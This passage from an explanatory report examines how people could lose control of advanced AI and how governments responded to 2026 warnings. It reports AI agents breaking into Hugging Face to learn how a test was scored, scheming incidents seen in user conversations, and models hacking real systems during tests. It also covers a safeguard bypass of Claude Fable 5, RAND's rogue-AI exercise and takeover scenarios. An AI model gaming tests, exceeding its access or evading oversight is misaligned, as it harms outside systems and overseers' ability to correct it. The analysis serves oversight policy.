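Researchers have tried the first of these on a large scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 conversations that users shared between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, and the monthly number grew almost fivefold over the period. Wider use of AI, or a greater willingness to post about such incidents, could explain part of that rise.

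A month after the study came out, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, which fits the second signal well. But the evidence came from the companies' own records, and outsiders had little of it until Hugging Face announced the attack.

Institutional compromise would be even harder to see from outside, because nobody breaks in, the institution that is harmed also operates the AI, and there may never be an incident to investigate. Public records might show that a ministry was buying from fewer suppliers, but only people inside could judge whether the ministry wanted that, and they might have stopped checking. One specialist expected cases in which AI simply did things and "humans allowed them to do that because they got lazy."

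Bollinger and colleagues place the chance to intervene after drift becomes detectable and before it becomes entrenched. Once it is entrenched, the institution has rearranged its work around the AI, so overruling the AI disrupts everything else. They propose an international monitoring body, at a cost of roughly $50 million for the first two to three years, that would treat small deviations as useful warnings. The body would in effect be looking for a middle period in Collingridge's dilemma, when people know enough to act and acting is not yet too disruptive. Such a period may not exist for every institution. In the example above, it appeared only when evidence accumulated faster or dependence grew more slowly.

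### Whether people would resist

Scenarios of gradual loss of control assume that people put up with it. At each step, people could instead vote for other politicians, demand regulation or stop buying AI products. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include every feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out those that would limit it. People interpret what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing than earlier generations were.

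Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both its companies and public debate. Some countries might therefore reverse the process while others let it continue. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

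People have reversed their dependence on other technologies too. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them 13 years later and have since almost eliminated them. Phasing out leaded gasoline took much longer. Doctors objected to it in the 1920s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

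These cases show that widespread use doesn't make a technology permanent. But manufacturers found affordable substitutes that did the same jobs, whereas the substitute for AI would be human labor, which by then would be slower and more expensive. Governments did terrible harm by waiting a century to ban lead, but they were still as able to ban it as they had been at the start. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, every year of delay over AI would also weaken the people who might want to act.

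The screenwriters' strike won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed writers. A strike by people whose work AI had already replaced would put no pressure on anyone. People would keep their votes for longer than this bargaining power, but they might see little reason to use them against AI while the economy was booming. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and expects that people whose jobs depend on AI could form a powerful group defending it.

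Differences between countries offer more hope, since a country that had kept its human skills could show others how to go back. But it would have to remain independent, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano acknowledged that the decline might look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year after things went wrong. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, objected in reply that any period of partial control would be unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had already lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything else. The slow decline in the first story could therefore end much faster than it began.

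### Planning without a known deadline

A long window is much less useful when no one knows when it will close. Suppose the last chance to reverse course is equally likely to come at any time between five and 25 years from now. The average is 15 years, but a response that takes 15 years has a 50% chance of finishing too late, and one that takes ten years has a 25% chance. Only a response that takes less than five years is sure to finish in time, so a careful government would have to plan as if the window were five years long.

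A long window gives people time to create the deadlines that a gradual process lacks. A legislature could allow an agency to use AI for a class of decisions for three years at a time, and require the agency to show before each renewal that it could still do the work without AI. Someone with authority would then have to review the evidence at each renewal, even if nothing had gone wrong. An agency's inability to work for a week without AI would be a much clearer sign of lost control than a fall in labor's share of income, and the first failure might come while most other agencies could still pass the test.

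## How fast governments respond to AI warnings

In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models one day after hearing that someone had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and 70 days later the government and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. Neither case involved an attempted takeover, but both have dated records that show how long a government takes to act on a warning about advanced AI and what slows it down.

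### What followed OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its agents were behind the attack. The table counts days from then.

| Step | Date (2026) | Days after disclosure | Connection with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A UN scientific panel publishes a brief on the incident | September 21 | 62 | Direct |
| Companies sign the White House Accord | September 29 | 70 | One cause among several |
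| California sues OpenAI | November 16 | 118 | Direct |
| Three bills are before Congress, none of them law | December 4 | 136 | Not established |
| Deadline for companies to hire outside auditors | December 31 | 163 | Through the accord |

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the voluntary accord, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding." The text only suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law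 over time.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists protections against unintended access to computer systems among the agreed standards, which fits what the agents did. But Rugaber and colleagues describe a meeting aimed more broadly at Americans' fears about AI, as local opposition to data centers grew. The attack was probably one of several pressures that led to the accord.

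California sued OpenAI over an attack that the state alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A lawsuit can make companies more careful, but it may take years to resolve, and filing one doesn't force a company to stop anything in the meantime.

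The deadline for hiring auditors comes from a task force that Trump set up after signing the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

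Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well, but this doesn't prove that the attack prompted the bill. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it on December 4, they would have taken effect in June 2028, nearly two years after the disclosure.

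Counting from July 21 also understates the response time, which starts at the first detectable sign. The agents' first message appeared on May 12, 70 days before OpenAI said anything in public. Signing the accord took 140 days from that message, and hiring the auditors will have taken 233 days if every company meets the deadline. Governments were unaware of the problem for the first 70 days, though some people inside OpenAI knew more. Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

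Hiring an auditor is also only the first step in an audit. An auditor who reviewed OpenAI's rules once or twice a year might have noticed that staff had too much freedom to let a suspicious test continue. The auditor is much less likely to have been there on the Saturday in June when on-call staff let one continue.

### The export control on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending their own and other people's software.

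Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards and told the company. According to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government learned of the finding on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. A source who spoke to Reuters gave a similar account, in which Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026).

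On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to comply. Export controls followed in an order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

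From release to shutdown, this took three days. The government's own part took about one.

It took much longer to find out how serious the flaw was. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The two sides then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

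Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

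The evidence that this was a false alarm comes mostly from tests by Anthropic, which had the most to gain from showing that the flaw was minor. But the government let the model return after a fairly narrow repair. If it was a false alarm, it kept users from the model for 18 days and did little lasting damage.

Officials in this case acted before they understood the problem. Two weeks later, OpenAI's on-call staff understood much of what the agents were doing but took no action. Acting first is far easier to defend when the action is reversible, and the Commerce Department reversed this one with another letter.

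### Why the June order came so quickly

The Commerce Department did not have to wait for Congress because, under its existing export rules, giving a foreign national access to a technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. Anthropic could also cut off every user at once, which no company could do with an AI that had copied itself onto other people's devices.

The administration was unusually ready to act against Anthropic. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to the Mythos models because of what they might do to the financial system, and national security officials were already uneasy about how many companies had access. Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan thinks these conflicts contributed to the order.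 The White House might have called a company it was on better terms with and given it a few weeks to fix the problem.

By contrast, OpenAI had begun containing its agents before governments heard that the agents were responsible. Officials had nothing obvious left to switch off, so they faced the slower task of deciding what rules should apply next time. None of the steps in the table used the power that the Commerce Department had used in June.

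That power would not have fitted the July incident very well anyway, because the government was vetting OpenAI's customers and the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, call the order the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations, and describe its effect on OpenAI too. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The next day, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert about agents misusing the server. A version of GPT-5.6 later took part in the attack.

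An export control on the agents' models might even have made things worse. It could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working with the models, including some who might have noticed what was going on, while the agents kept running.

The warning also reached the government partly by chance, which is not reassuring. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards before the release, yet the warning came from a private company, through an executive who happened to be on the phone with the right people. If that call had been a week later, the response would probably have taken ten days instead of three. Amazon had told Anthropic promptly, but a company that hears of a flaw in its own product may reasonably decide to fix it without telling the government.

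### RAND's simulated attack

There have been few real emergencies, so some of the evidence comes from simulated ones. RAND ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, as part of its "Day After AGI" series. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them very senior. The rest were analysts, and only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials.

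The exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' second meeting is set a week later, after investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

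In the first meeting, the participants struggled because each suspect called for a different response, and the responses conflicted. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the participants would want China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. A president who wrongly blamed China might therefore mobilize against the country whose cooperation mattered most.

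The participants were also reluctant to wait for a clear answer, because they feared more attacks. The less they knew about what might come next, the more they favored aggressive and disruptive measures. They found some actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

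In every run, participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but questioned whether the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies owned most of what they wanted to switch off, and some of the manufacturers were abroad. The government would also have to ask the owners of the affected networks what the AI was doing. Many participants thought the agents had spread so far by the second meeting that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted a detailed plan prepared before the crisis, but thought the United States hadn't done the thinking or built the capabilities to produce one.

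The exercises don't measure how long any of this would take. The facilitator moved the story forward by a week, and the scenario revealed the culprit on schedule, whether or not anyone had worked out how to identify it. In the real attack on Hugging Face, it took nine days from the break-in to identify whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI made the connection itself. A threat that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold in the week that RAND's exercises skipped and eightfold in those nine days. Agents that no company recognized as its own would presumably take longer to trace.

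The shortage of plans is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the invented timetable. However, it dates from 2025, and some preparations have started since. After the export control, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of serious misuse. Those promises might help officials understand an Anthropic model faster, but they would not help anyone disconnect a water pump.

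### No agreed point at which to act

A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness found that the lack of a clear threshold for responding to a loss of control also causes delay. When a fire alarm sounds, people leave the building without first agreeing on how large the fire is. But an official who hears that AI agents have been using a server they shouldn't has to decide what kind of event this is, whose job it is, and whether it is bad enough to justify interrupting anyone.

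Both cases from 2026 show the effect of lacking a clear rule. OpenAI's staff had an alert but no rule requiring them to stop the test. The Commerce Department had no published standard for how bad a flaw must be. It could therefore act at once, but Anthropic could object that the standard it applied would halt the release of every new model if used across the industry. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If officials received 20 reports like Amazon's about one company in a year, and each led to an 18-day shutdown, the shutdowns would add up to 360 days. No government would keep that up, and officials might start ignoring reports after a few false alarms.

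Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such flaws. Each flaw would be rated on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The flaw Amazon found would presumably get a mixed score. It added little, since weaker models could do the same things, but it took hardly any skill to use, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The scale covers people misusing a model, so it would not have helped OpenAI's staff in June, when the agents were acting on their own.

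The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposed five warning levels in February 2026. Unlike a single threshold, graded levels let officials respond to a weak sign with a small step instead of waiting until the evidence justifies a drastic one. But someone still has to assign the level, and two sensible people could have disagreed completely about which level OpenAI's June alert warranted.

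### Whether warning shots change anything

Many people who worry about AI expect or at least hope that a frightening but survivable incident will persuade governments to act. RAND based its exercises on the related assumption that US policy on very advanced AI will probably develop through crises, because lawmakers are unlikely to settle it in advance.

Nate Soares, of MIRI, disagreed in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). Soares's main evidence was the response to COVID-19. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments still had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few companies profit from this work, so banning it should be much easier than restraining AI. Since the pandemic had not led to a ban, Soares saw little reason to expect an AI accident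 to produce the far harder agreement needed to restrain AI.

The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic was never a clear warning about laboratories. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused it, whereas nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The US government did restrict funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. This suggests that warnings can have an effect but may take years to do so.

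The events of 2026 are a better test of Soares's argument. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its most capable models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Irving estimates that a group not much larger than this could slow AI development substantially. On September 29, six company leaders and President Trump signed a joint document, whose terms Basu summarizes as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success.

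This is close to what Soares predicted. The warning was real and the right people were present, but the only result was a promise to hire auditors.

Companies did respond in other ways. OpenAI paused some of its training and rewrote its rules for alerts. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those cases might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Amodei and Altman also committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. These changes are valuable, but the companies can reverse them.

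The export control fits Soares's view less well. It was compulsory and took effect in a day, though there had been no known harm. Weeks later, a break-in at another company led to a voluntary agreement, reached 70 days after the break-in. Judging by these two cases, the amount of harm does not determine how forcefully a government reacts. When officials imposed the export control in June, they already had a legal power they could use, a product they could order off the market and a quarrel with the company that made it.

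Soares's argument therefore holds up fairly well for new laws and badly for emergency orders. The conclusion about laws is provisional, because less than five months had passed by early December, and Congress rarely passes anything important that fast. An emergency order also doesn't show that a government has understood a warning. The Commerce Department was reacting to a flaw in a product's safeguards against misuse, so the June order is weak evidence of how officials would treat signs that a model was plotting against its developer.

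### Authority that people can use in time

*Who Can Say No?*, from October 2026, argues that people give up control of AI through organizations in which nobody is in a position to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome." People therefore control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it. This is nearly the same condition as completing a response before the point of no return, but it also requires specifying who would respond.

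The paper distinguishes technical control, where somebody could stop the system, from institutional control, where particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. OpenAI had technical control throughout, but on June 27 nobody with the authority to stop the test thought they should, so this control was of no use for another three weeks.

AI companies build the systems and decide when to use them. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and publish warnings but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. The accord leaves most of this division of control unchanged. Its auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and the published terms don't allow them to halt a test or a release.

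Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that a power to stop a system is unproven until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, the Commerce Department proved its power over released models in June, when it took two of them offline. No outside body has shown that it can stop a model running inside a laboratory, where both the July incident and the story of *AI 2027* begin.

Even someone with full authority needs time to check what they are deciding about. The paper recommends that companies publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. Suppose a company trains a new model every 60 days and a proper check takes 90. Each check, however well done, would finish a month after the model had been replaced. If AI halved the time needed to build a model but not the time needed to check it, the results would arrive two months after the replacement.

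The paper is more hopeful than Soares about safeguards that start small. It examines fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the rule that halts stock trading when prices fall too fast, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and became legally binding only later. The accord could develop the same way, and its text leaves room for that. But regulators had decades to learn from bank failures before the rules worked reasonably well. The UN panel's brief warns against assuming that the same will be possible with AI, because people's success in stopping OpenAI's agents does not ensure that they could control more capable ones.
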